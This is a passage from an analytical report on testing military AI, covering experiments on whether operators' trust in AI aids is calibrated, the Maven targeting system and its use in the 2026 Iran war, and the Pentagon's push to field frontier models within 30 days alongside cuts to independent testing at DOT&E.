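| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 | 92 |

Both operators accept 80 per cent of the system's advice, and the system is right 80 per cent of the time. The first operator accepts 80 per cent of the right recommendations and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, the same result as accepting at random. The second accepts 95 per cent of the right ones and only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A tester who counted only acceptances would miss this difference and conclude that both operators trust the system exactly as much as it deserves.

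Because there are only two possible labels, an operator who rejects a wrong label chooses the right one. The first operator therefore makes 68 correct decisions (64 + 4) and the second makes 92 (76 + 16). The system alone would have made 80, so the first operator makes the results worse.

To measure whether operators' trust is calibrated, testers have to know which recommendations were right, and they need enough wrong ones. If a system errs once in 100 cases, an operator who works through 100 cases will have about one chance to catch an error. Testers can plant more errors, but that may change how operators behave. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people over-rely more on an aid that is constantly accurate than on one whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore be more watchful in a test full of planted errors than they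 would be in service.

Tests with people are also small. An AI component can be tested on millions of cases, but Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) say in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that testers might at best get tens of participants for most systems. They add that tests with people traditionally come late in development. Yet the results can change which of two systems is the better choice. If operators correct none of the errors of a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the team is also right 95 per cent of the time. A team using a system that is right 90 per cent of the time would reach almost 97 per cent if its operators corrected two-thirds of the system's errors and rejected none of its right answers.

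### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people about it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reproduces a scale from an experiment with an imaginary combat identification aid, which includes statements such as "I am wary of the aid" and "I can trust that red lights indicate terrorists". Razin and Alexander recommend short questionnaires during a task and longer ones between missions, because too many questions tire people and lead them to answer carelessly. Some scales produce a single trust score, while others separately measure parts of trust, such as trust in a system's competence and in its purpose, which can help testers find out why someone distrusts it.

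These scores describe the person, so testers also have to measure the system to establish whether the trust is calibrated, or "warranted" as *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) calls it.

Questionnaires also capture only what people are conscious of, so researchers watch how people behave as well. They record whether people accept the system's advice, how long they spend checking it, and whether they turn the system off. Physiological signals, such as heart rate and eye movements, can add evidence without interrupting the task.

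DARPA's air-combat programme combined several of these measures. Researchers at the University of Iowa put sensors in a two-seat L-29 jet to record a pilot's physiological responses. A safety pilot in the front seat flew manoeuvres generated by an AI, so that the AI seemed to be flying to the pilot in the back. The pilot in the back managed a simulated battle, and the researchers compared the time spent on the battle with the time spent looking outside to check on the aircraft.

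A pilot who keeps looking outside may distrust the AI or simply have good habits. A raised heart rate might come from fear of the AI or from a hard turn. Razin and Alexander therefore recommend combining surveys with behavioural and physiological measures. Even together, these measures show only how much someone trusts a system, so testers still have to compare that trust with how well the system was flying at the time.

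### The Pentagon's centre for measuring calibrated trust

In 2023 the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* reported that the center would help the armed forces assess systems that use AI. The Potomac Officers Club put the center's funding at about $20 million.

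The centre's guidebook (Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice, April 2025) recommends how to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine-learning models, and emphasises "system trustworthiness and operator trust" (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026). In August the centre published *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), which advises teams on promoting trustworthiness while they prepare the data, before there is a model to test.

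The Army's armaments laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, set out to measure soldiers' trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks, first without robots and then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
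| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a lethal drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission planning in platoon exercises |
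| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones, and 6 trained with the armed robot |

The researchers used the virtual environment to reproduce mistakes from the table-top and force-on-force events. Soldiers could then experience realistic human and machine failures without danger from live weapons, which is a good way to study trust early.

The laboratory also wrote its own questionnaire, because researchers had validated the existing ones mainly on civilians and on young personnel with little operational experience. Soldiers at West Point, the US Army's academy, helped the laboratory add questions about whether a soldier would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

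The questionnaire did not work well. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to vary together, and found four groups. Three concerned whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was odd because it contained positive questions about trust that counted negatively in the model. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust" and noted that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

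The live-fire event came closest to testing whether operators' trust changes with a system's performance. The researchers divided the drone operators into three groups, whose drones had different levels of success. The exercise stopped when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it aligned the weapon's sights and completed a round of practice.

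Mezzacappa and colleagues report no trust scores from any event and were still analysing the data when they published. Their work is useful evidence on how to study soldiers' trust in the field, but it does not yet show whether that trust was calibrated.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

In an early military experiment, published in 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people use a simulated aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. The aid's reliability varied, and half the participants were told what it was. Those who knew adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when the reliability changed. But participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability were not correlated with how much they relied on it, although their trust was correlated with both. The correlations are weak evidence because there were so few participants, but they suggest that people can know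 how reliable an aid is without acting on that knowledge.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 70 people recruited at a Canadian university. The participants looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a box wherever it detected a mine, and it classified about 83 of every 100 images correctly. On its low setting, it raised false alarms on 6 of 50 empty images and missed 11 of 50 mines. On its high setting, it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. The researchers told half the participants which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect.

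Participants who knew the aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more. Their general readiness to report a mine was the same on both of the aid's settings, while the other participants reported mines more readily on the setting where the aid did. But knowing the false-alarm rate did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell images with mines from images without them. The extra trust is therefore poor evidence of calibration, although Knocton and colleagues recommend giving users this information partly to increase their trust.

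Participants did not gain much from the aid. After practice, they judged 84 per cent of images correctly when working alone, 81 per cent with the aid on its low setting and 82 per cent with it on its high setting. A person who combined their own judgement perfectly with the aid's could have reached about 90 per cent if their errors had been independent of the aid's.

A single reliability figure could hardly have produced that result. It can help people decide how readily to accept boxes in general, but it doesn't show which boxes are false. To become like the second operator in the example above, a person needs information that varies from case to case. The German drone detector, for example, missed far more drones in urban scenes than over water. Evidence of this kind could help because an operator can see whether there are buildings in the picture.

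The figure also has to fit the conditions of use. Knocton and colleagues suggest telling operators what share of alarms are correct, which was about 79 per cent on the high setting in their experiment. As with the earlier example of a detector on patrol, that share falls sharply when targets are rare. It would be less than 4 per cent if only one image in 100 contained a mine.

The participants were novices, who may mistake a false alarm for a mine. Trained sonar operators should recognise more of the aid's errors and might make better use of the same information.

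### Cadets and an aid "extensively tested"

An experiment on identifying aircraft came closer to measuring whether people respond to test evidence. Horowitz and Kahn first ran it in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

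In the results, published in 2024, people with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more confident in an AI aid before they know enough to doubt it.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. In some rounds participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others that it was still being tested and trained. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from the tested adviser than after advice from the one still being tested (8.5 per cent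 against 4.6). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. Among the public, the description of the testing had almost no effect (11.7 per cent against 11.4).

Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested system is generally sensible, but the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing and saw no test results. An official or a vendor could produce the same effect just by saying that a system had been tested.

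The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did. In easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

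They also report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice roughly 45 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the researchers analysed 516. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

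It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They had more education about AI, but knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. They scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds and the public 52 per cent, but the cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for this. Other differences, such as military training, nationality or the three years between the surveys, could have contributed.

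Cadets and the public had almost the same average score on the trust questionnaire (0.61 and 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A tester who relied on the questionnaire would have missed the difference in behaviour.

### Too much trust in one experiment, too little in another

Other experiments on the use of force have produced conflicting results on whether people rely on AI too much. In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified targets as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which the researchers had generated at random. Participants should have ignored it, but they changed their answers often enough to reduce their accuracy by about 20 per cent in each experiment. They were more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse,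 which suggests that unreliable advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than unreliable advice to shoot.

Israeli military personnel showed the opposite tendency. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it with 2,015 personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in his essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was largest when many civilians might be harmed. He and his colleagues found no evidence that participants deferred to the AI.

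This study was large and had relevant participants, but it measured their willingness to approve strikes, not whether the strikes were justified. Greater caution towards the AI is a mistake only if the AI is as reliable as the officers. Participants may also behave more carefully in a study than in a war. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) contrasted the result with reports, also mentioned in the paper, that operators approved some of the real Lavender system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong, so this comparison is uncertain too.

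The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes experiments in which participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. Its findings suggest that users may also give an AI tool's data no weight at all, contrary to what most researchers assume.

Such disregard can be as deadly as overtrust. Kahn and colleagues cite the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

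These results can all be true because the tasks differed. People lean on advice when they doubt their own answer. In the overtrust experiments, participants whose first answer was wrong were less confident and more likely to change it, whereas the cadets could check the easier aircraft for themselves. A service therefore cannot assume that its operators will generally overtrust or undertrust AI, and has to test them on the task they will do.

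### Explanations, training and experience

In the Israeli study, changing the interface to give more detail about the intelligence behind a recommendation did make participants as willing to approve strikes recommended by the AI as those recommended by officers. This removed their reluctance to use the AI, but it improved their judgement only if they would also have rejected a bad recommendation that came with a plausible explanation.

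Razin and Alexander doubt that explanations would calibrate operators' trust. They cite research in which people decided whether to trust the system from a quick overall impression instead of examining each explanation critically. The appearance of transparency alone could increase trust. Too much explanation can also overload operators, who then rely on the system because they have no time to do anything else. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias supports designs that make people check the AI's output for themselves. For instance, a target display could have operators identify a target before it shows the AI's identification.

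Experience seems to help operators judge automated systems individually. When one drone in a swarm is unreliable, operators may distrust all of them, which researchers call the pull-down effect. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that experienced fighter pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, and concludes that the effect can be reduced. This matters for the Air Force's combat drones because a pilot may have to direct several at once that run different software.

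But experience alone does not guarantee calibrated trust. People learn from errors only if they find out about them, and Knocton's participants received no feedback after the practice round. Razin and Alexander also cite experiments in which people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency after watching it make dangerous mistakes. They recommend starting with simple or low-risk tasks and using simulators to let people experience a system's limits.

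None of these experiments directly compares test data, training, experience and interface design, so it is still uncertain how much each matters relative to the others. The evidence suggests that a reliability figure mainly changes how willing people are to rely on an aid in general. To tell good advice from bad, they need a way to check individual cases, such as practice with known failures or a warning when conditions are unfavourable. Testers could find out which works best by giving one group a summary of the test results, a second group equal time in a simulator and a third group an on-screen warning, then comparing how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepts.

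### When an update makes good habits wrong

Operators who have learned where a system fails may perform worse after the system improves. Suppose the second operator in the earlier example did so well because she noticed that the system was usually wrong about aircraft near the edge of the picture. She rejected all 20 recommendations there, 16 of which were wrong.

Developers then retrain the system. It is now correct in 90 cases out of 100, including every case near the edge, and its ten errors are all in the middle of the picture. If nobody tells her and she keeps her old habit, she will reject 20 correct recommendations and accept ten wrong ones. Her correct decisions will fall from 92 to 70, although the system has improved from 80 to 90.

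Knocton and colleagues' results suggest that people can also adapt to a change without realising it. Participants who did not know about the change of setting became more willing to report mines when the aid raised more alarms, although mines were no more common, while those who knew were steadier. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) likewise argues that people have to recalibrate their trust when a system's performance fluctuates.

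If testers told the second operator only that accuracy had risen from 80 to 90 per cent, she would still not know that the errors now occurred in different cases. Testers would have to compare the two versions case by case and tell her which of her habits no longer apply. They could then give her a short simulator session containing the new errors. If developers release versions faster than operators can relearn them, a slightly less accurate version that makes errors in familiar cases may be the better choice.

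### Whether operators or engineers should define trust

The Army's researchers began by recording soldiers as they planned, fought and reviewed mock battles, to learn what trust in an autonomous weapon means to the people who would use it. The case for this approach is that operators bear the consequences of a failure and know which errors matter. Razin and Alexander give the example of a system that is 93 per cent accurate at a task other than the one the operator needs. An engineer might be satisfied with that score, but the operator would have good reason not to trust the system.

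Pomales and Charnetzki propose a trustworthiness metric based on how developers built the system. The lead tester, programme managers and other specialists use checklists to assess, for example, whether end users helped to develop the requirements, whether the system logs its activity and whether developers have defined the limits of the hardware. They can do this before a working system exists, so the metric suits early testing. But the checklists don't cover how operators use the system, so a team could complete every item and still produce a detector that operators misuse.

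Operators' confidence is a poor measure of a system's reliability, which is a reason not to leave the definition to them. People in the overtrust experiments followed random advice, and Patriot crews were confident in false tracks. No operator sees enough cases to notice a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses. After a good week with a system, an operator may sincerely trust it for a task at which it often fails.

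This is a good argument against letting operators decide by themselves how reliable a system is, since testers are better placed to measure how often errors occur. Operators can still decide what the system must be reliable at, because they know better which tasks and errors matter. If soldiers trust a detector to find drones over towns but measurements show that it misses most of them, the service should change the training, the display or the permitted use.

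## Maven and the 2026 rule to field new models within 30 days

Soldiers did much of the early testing of Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project. It began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video, and US forces now use it to choose targets and order strikes. For years, developers released new versions every few months, and soldiers tried them in exercises and reported what went wrong. In January 2026 the Pentagon set a much faster pace for AI in general, telling its AI office to arrange for new commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. By then it had cut about half the civilian posts at DOT&E, its independent test office.

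### From drone video to a targeting platform

Maven's first demonstration used a crude model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, had paid a start-up $120,000 to train it on unclassified drone footage. The demonstration was enough to persuade the deputy defence secretary, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

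*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the team then sent its algorithms to special operations forces in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. After a contractor worked with these users, the models began to help occasionally. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. The Somalia deployment was in effect an early user test, and a low-risk one, because the operators could go back to watching the video themselves.

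Palantir, a data analysis company, later built the main interface, the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other sources on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user can confirm the target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

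Large language models, which work with text, came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, to classified networks. Language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections, answer an analyst's questions and suggest courses of action. Adding them made the platform harder to test. Testers can count the errors in yellow boxes by comparing them with labelled images, but they have no such label for a suggested course of action.

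### Exercises as continuous testing

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began adapting Maven for artillery in 2020 through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The Department of War says the series started as a table-top exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters and now runs three times a year. In a live-fire trial in summer 2020, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

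*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method, based on interviews and a visit to one of the exercises. Development ran in 90-day cycles. Leaders set goals instead of fixed requirements, and sometimes gave several companies the same task to compare their approaches. The corps then tried the results in an exercise, starting with simple simulations and ending with live rounds fired at practice targets. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. The programme also hired a separate contractor, MORSE Corporation, to test continuously, so that the companies that wrote the algorithms were not the only ones testing them.

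This revealed faults that a single test might have missed. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. These soldiers could calibrate their trust because they had used successive versions of the algorithms and could ask the developers about them.

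Most of today's users have had no such experience. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Someone who joined in those months may not recognise a failing algorithm.

The exercises produced better evidence about speed than about accuracy. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. Passing a target, one step in the process, now takes less than a minute, according to C4ISRNet. Commanders had told the team they would judge it by targeting efficiency, so the team improved that. A practice range also has few hospitals or civilian lorries that an algorithm could mistake for a target.

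### Accuracy figures, and how old they are

The best-known accuracy figures come from tests reported in 2024, in which analysts working with the corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. If these are the shares of objects that each found, and their misses were independent, an analyst who searched every image with Maven's help could find about 94 per cent. An analyst who looked only where Maven had drawn a box could find at most 60 per cent. Maven could therefore lead analysts to find more or fewer objects than they would alone, depending on how they used it.

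Accuracy also depended heavily on the surroundings, because the training images mainly showed deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rates fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Correcting such a weakness takes time because one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

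These figures are old, and the current models are probably much better. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no newer error rate. The figures officials have published since then cover users, targets and minutes saved.

### The Iran campaign and what is public about testing

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Claude, working through Maven, generated and ranked targets.

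*Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (Geo News, 2026) reported that Maven also used Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In a sworn statement, Stanley credited Grok with enabling forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026) explains that the government submitted this statement in a lawsuit over pollution from an xAI data centre, to argue that national security required the site. Stanley therefore had a reason to stress Grok's contribution.

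None of this is evidence of accuracy, because a building that analysts wrongly identified still counts as a target struck. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an admiral said that people always make the final decision. How much protection this gives depends on how long they have to decide. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision, about as long as the Patriot crew had before it fired on the Tornado.

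Manson's reporting suggests that this pressure is real. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media's (2026) summary of her account, language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, while the ability to cross-check was "quietly eroding". CSIS, by contrast, says that the platform can speed up decisions without losing rigour. Neither account includes measurements of how often users catch wrong recommendations, which would do most to settle the question.

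Little has been published about Maven's testing. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, started a pilot in 2024 to accredit models that analyse imagery and location data. NGA (2024) says the pilot evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency created a standard summary sheet for models and had accredited two. One came from NGA's own Maven programme, so the agency was judging its own work in that case.

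Accreditation is reasonable evidence that developers followed a sound procedure. It does not show outsiders how often the model is wrong in snow, and it does not cover the language models or how people use the whole platform. *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (ISS Tracker, May 2026) describes a 90-day process for companies seeking NGA accreditation for their image models, three times as long as the Pentagon's new target for commercial models.

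### The January 2026 strategy

The 30-day target comes from a memorandum that the Secretary of Defense signed on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) tells its AI office, CDAO, to set up a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The department makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The target covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models from leading AI companies.

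Kane and Chaudhry describe the rule as a requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days. The memorandum itself is a little weaker, since it requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy a model that quickly but does not order every unit to switch. But it also requires monthly reports on deployment speed, and makes future funding depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. A programme manager who delayed a new model for another month of tests would look worse on the speed measure.

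The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside rules on contracting, hiring and data sharing. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive the law requiring DOT&E to approve the operational test plans of major programmes, but it can waive the Pentagon's own test policies. In its 2025 review, GAO recommended that the Pentagon put its requirements for early testing in those policies. Even if the Pentagon does so, the board could exempt an AI programme from them the next month.

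The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing and set up the board. Since August 2025 the same official has also supervised CDAO. That office is responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI and, since a reorganisation ordered in March 2026, for the Maven Smart System.

### The case for speed

Supporters of the strategy argue that delay can cause harm, because troops go on using a worse tool while a useful one is kept in testing. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if Google, whose employees had objected to working on Maven, had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. The head of Air Force special operations said that an AI tool his command used in combat during the Iran war "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

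The general argument is sound, but these examples are weak evidence for it. Maven was not involved in the Kabul strike, and nobody can tell whether its models would have recognised the civilians. A commander's impression that a tool saved aircraft is more direct evidence, but it lacks a comparison. The same reasoning can favour waiting if the new tool is worse than the old one.

Supporters also argue that people learn more from using a system than from trials, and Maven is their best evidence. Laboratory scores would not have predicted that operators in Somalia would unplug the system. The strategy calls for collecting users' feedback "within days not years", and some units already work this way. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts sat with staff at US Transportation Command during the Iran war and prototyped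 dozens of applications.

How much people learn through use depends on the task. A logistics planner soon finds out when a predicted delivery does not arrive. An analyst who approves a strike on the wrong building may never find out, or may do so only months later from an investigation. Scarlet Dragon worked well partly because the organisers knew what was on the range and could check every answer. Learning through use is therefore a better argument for fielding supply software quickly than for fielding targeting software quickly.

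The hardest objection for advocates of long tests to answer is that commercial models change quickly. Suppose a developer releases a better model every four months and the Pentagon takes a year to test each one. By the time a model reaches a unit, the developer has released three newer ones. The test report describes a model that the developer may no longer support, while an enemy may be using the latest version. For such reasons, the strategy concludes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model which does not always behave as intended can still be worth fielding.

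This is a good argument against a year-long test at the end, but it doesn't show that testers need less evidence. They could build the test questions, labelled images and simulated missions before a model comes out, then run the model through all of them in a few days and compare it with its predecessor. Thirty days might be enough for that. Trials with people are harder to shorten, because operators need time to relearn where each version fails.

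### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security enterprise. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces a Biden-era memorandum and directs agencies to make frontier models available "without delay", but sets no 30-day limit of its own. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says it offers only "lip service" to civil liberties.

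The memorandum is more mixed for testers than those titles suggest. It makes assurance one of its four pillars and requires "rigorous" testing. It sets a demanding standard for robustness, defining it as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not designed for. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Without that clause, a supplier could silently update its model and make earlier test results unreliable.

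The timing is less encouraging, because the 30-day target came into force almost nine months before standard test methods were due. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit those methods for review by White House officials. A proposed test range for AI depends on Congress funding it.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not identify an office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it. They are mostly right, although the memorandum names the officials who must write the methods. It does not specify who will apply those methods to each new model, what staff they will have, or who can stop a model that fails.

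### Unmapped failures and too few evaluators

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the case for speed. They think many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, and that testing once and deploying permanently is obsolete for models that keep changing. But they criticize the Pentagon for removing the barriers without building the capacity to evaluate the models that now get through.

They argue that rushed evaluation leaves a model's failure modes unidentified. Some operators may then defer to fluent recommendations that come with precise coordinates and a ranked list, in line with research on automation bias. Others may be surprised by a failure, stop trusting the system and work around it, as the operators in Somalia did. If operators avoid the system, fielding it quickly has no benefit.

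To show how unreliable the models can be, Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark in which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now old and the questions were not military, so the figures are a poor guide to Maven today. The wide range is more informative because it suggests that a model's reliability on one task is weak evidence of its reliability on another, so testers need to check each military use separately.

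The supply of models has grown much faster than the means of checking them. On 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to provide frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, evaluators would face 32 a year, or about one every 11 days. Even if they finished each evaluation within 30 days, they would usually have two or three under way at once, not counting evaluations of the many systems that each model might be part of.

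The Pentagon set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry reported that by mid-August it had missed the deadline and had said nothing publicly about the projects' status. The demonstrations were supposed to provide evidence that quick cycles of field use and correction also work outside the 18th Airborne Corps.

### The cuts to independent testing

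Outside testers might have filled some of this gap, but the Pentagon was cutting their numbers. GAO's June 2026 report counts the civilian posts authorised at DOT&E before and after the Secretary of Defense ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
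| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

DOT&E also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons besides the cuts. It went from about one civilian post for every three programmes to about one for every four. These ratios leave out military staff and contractors, so the true workload differs somewhat. Still, staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

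Oversight is thinnest on the rapid purchasing route for prototypes and early fielding. Scanlon reported that in February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on that route, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. GAO suggested that Congress might need to require such oversight explicitly.

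A second GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), found that CDAO faced staffing and collaboration problems in putting the Pentagon's own rules for responsible AI into practice. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. At that time, the office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO recommended that CDAO address the staffing problem and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum where the Pentagon's components are meant to resolve such issues.

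In August 2026 DOT&E also removed its public reports from its website, which made it harder for outsiders to see what testers had found. Terrill reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had written to demand an explanation. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. POGO, a watchdog group, found that anyone with the address could still reach the files on 17 August, which made the security argument less convincing. POGO also republished the reports.

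By law, DOT&E must still send Congress an unclassified annual report. But engineers, journalists and allied governments also used the public reports. Those reports are the source of much of what outsiders know about how often operational tests find faults that earlier tests missed. If they stay offline, nobody outside government will be able to work out how often this happens with AI-enabled systems.

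### Whether insiders' evidence can replace an outsider's

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it had stopped relying on programmes to judge their own weapons. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* gives two of the reasons: an army anti-aircraft gun that failed embarrassingly, and the M16 rifle, whose malfunctions killed soldiers in combat. The programmes DOT&E dropped from its list after the 2025 cuts included the Army's new rifle.

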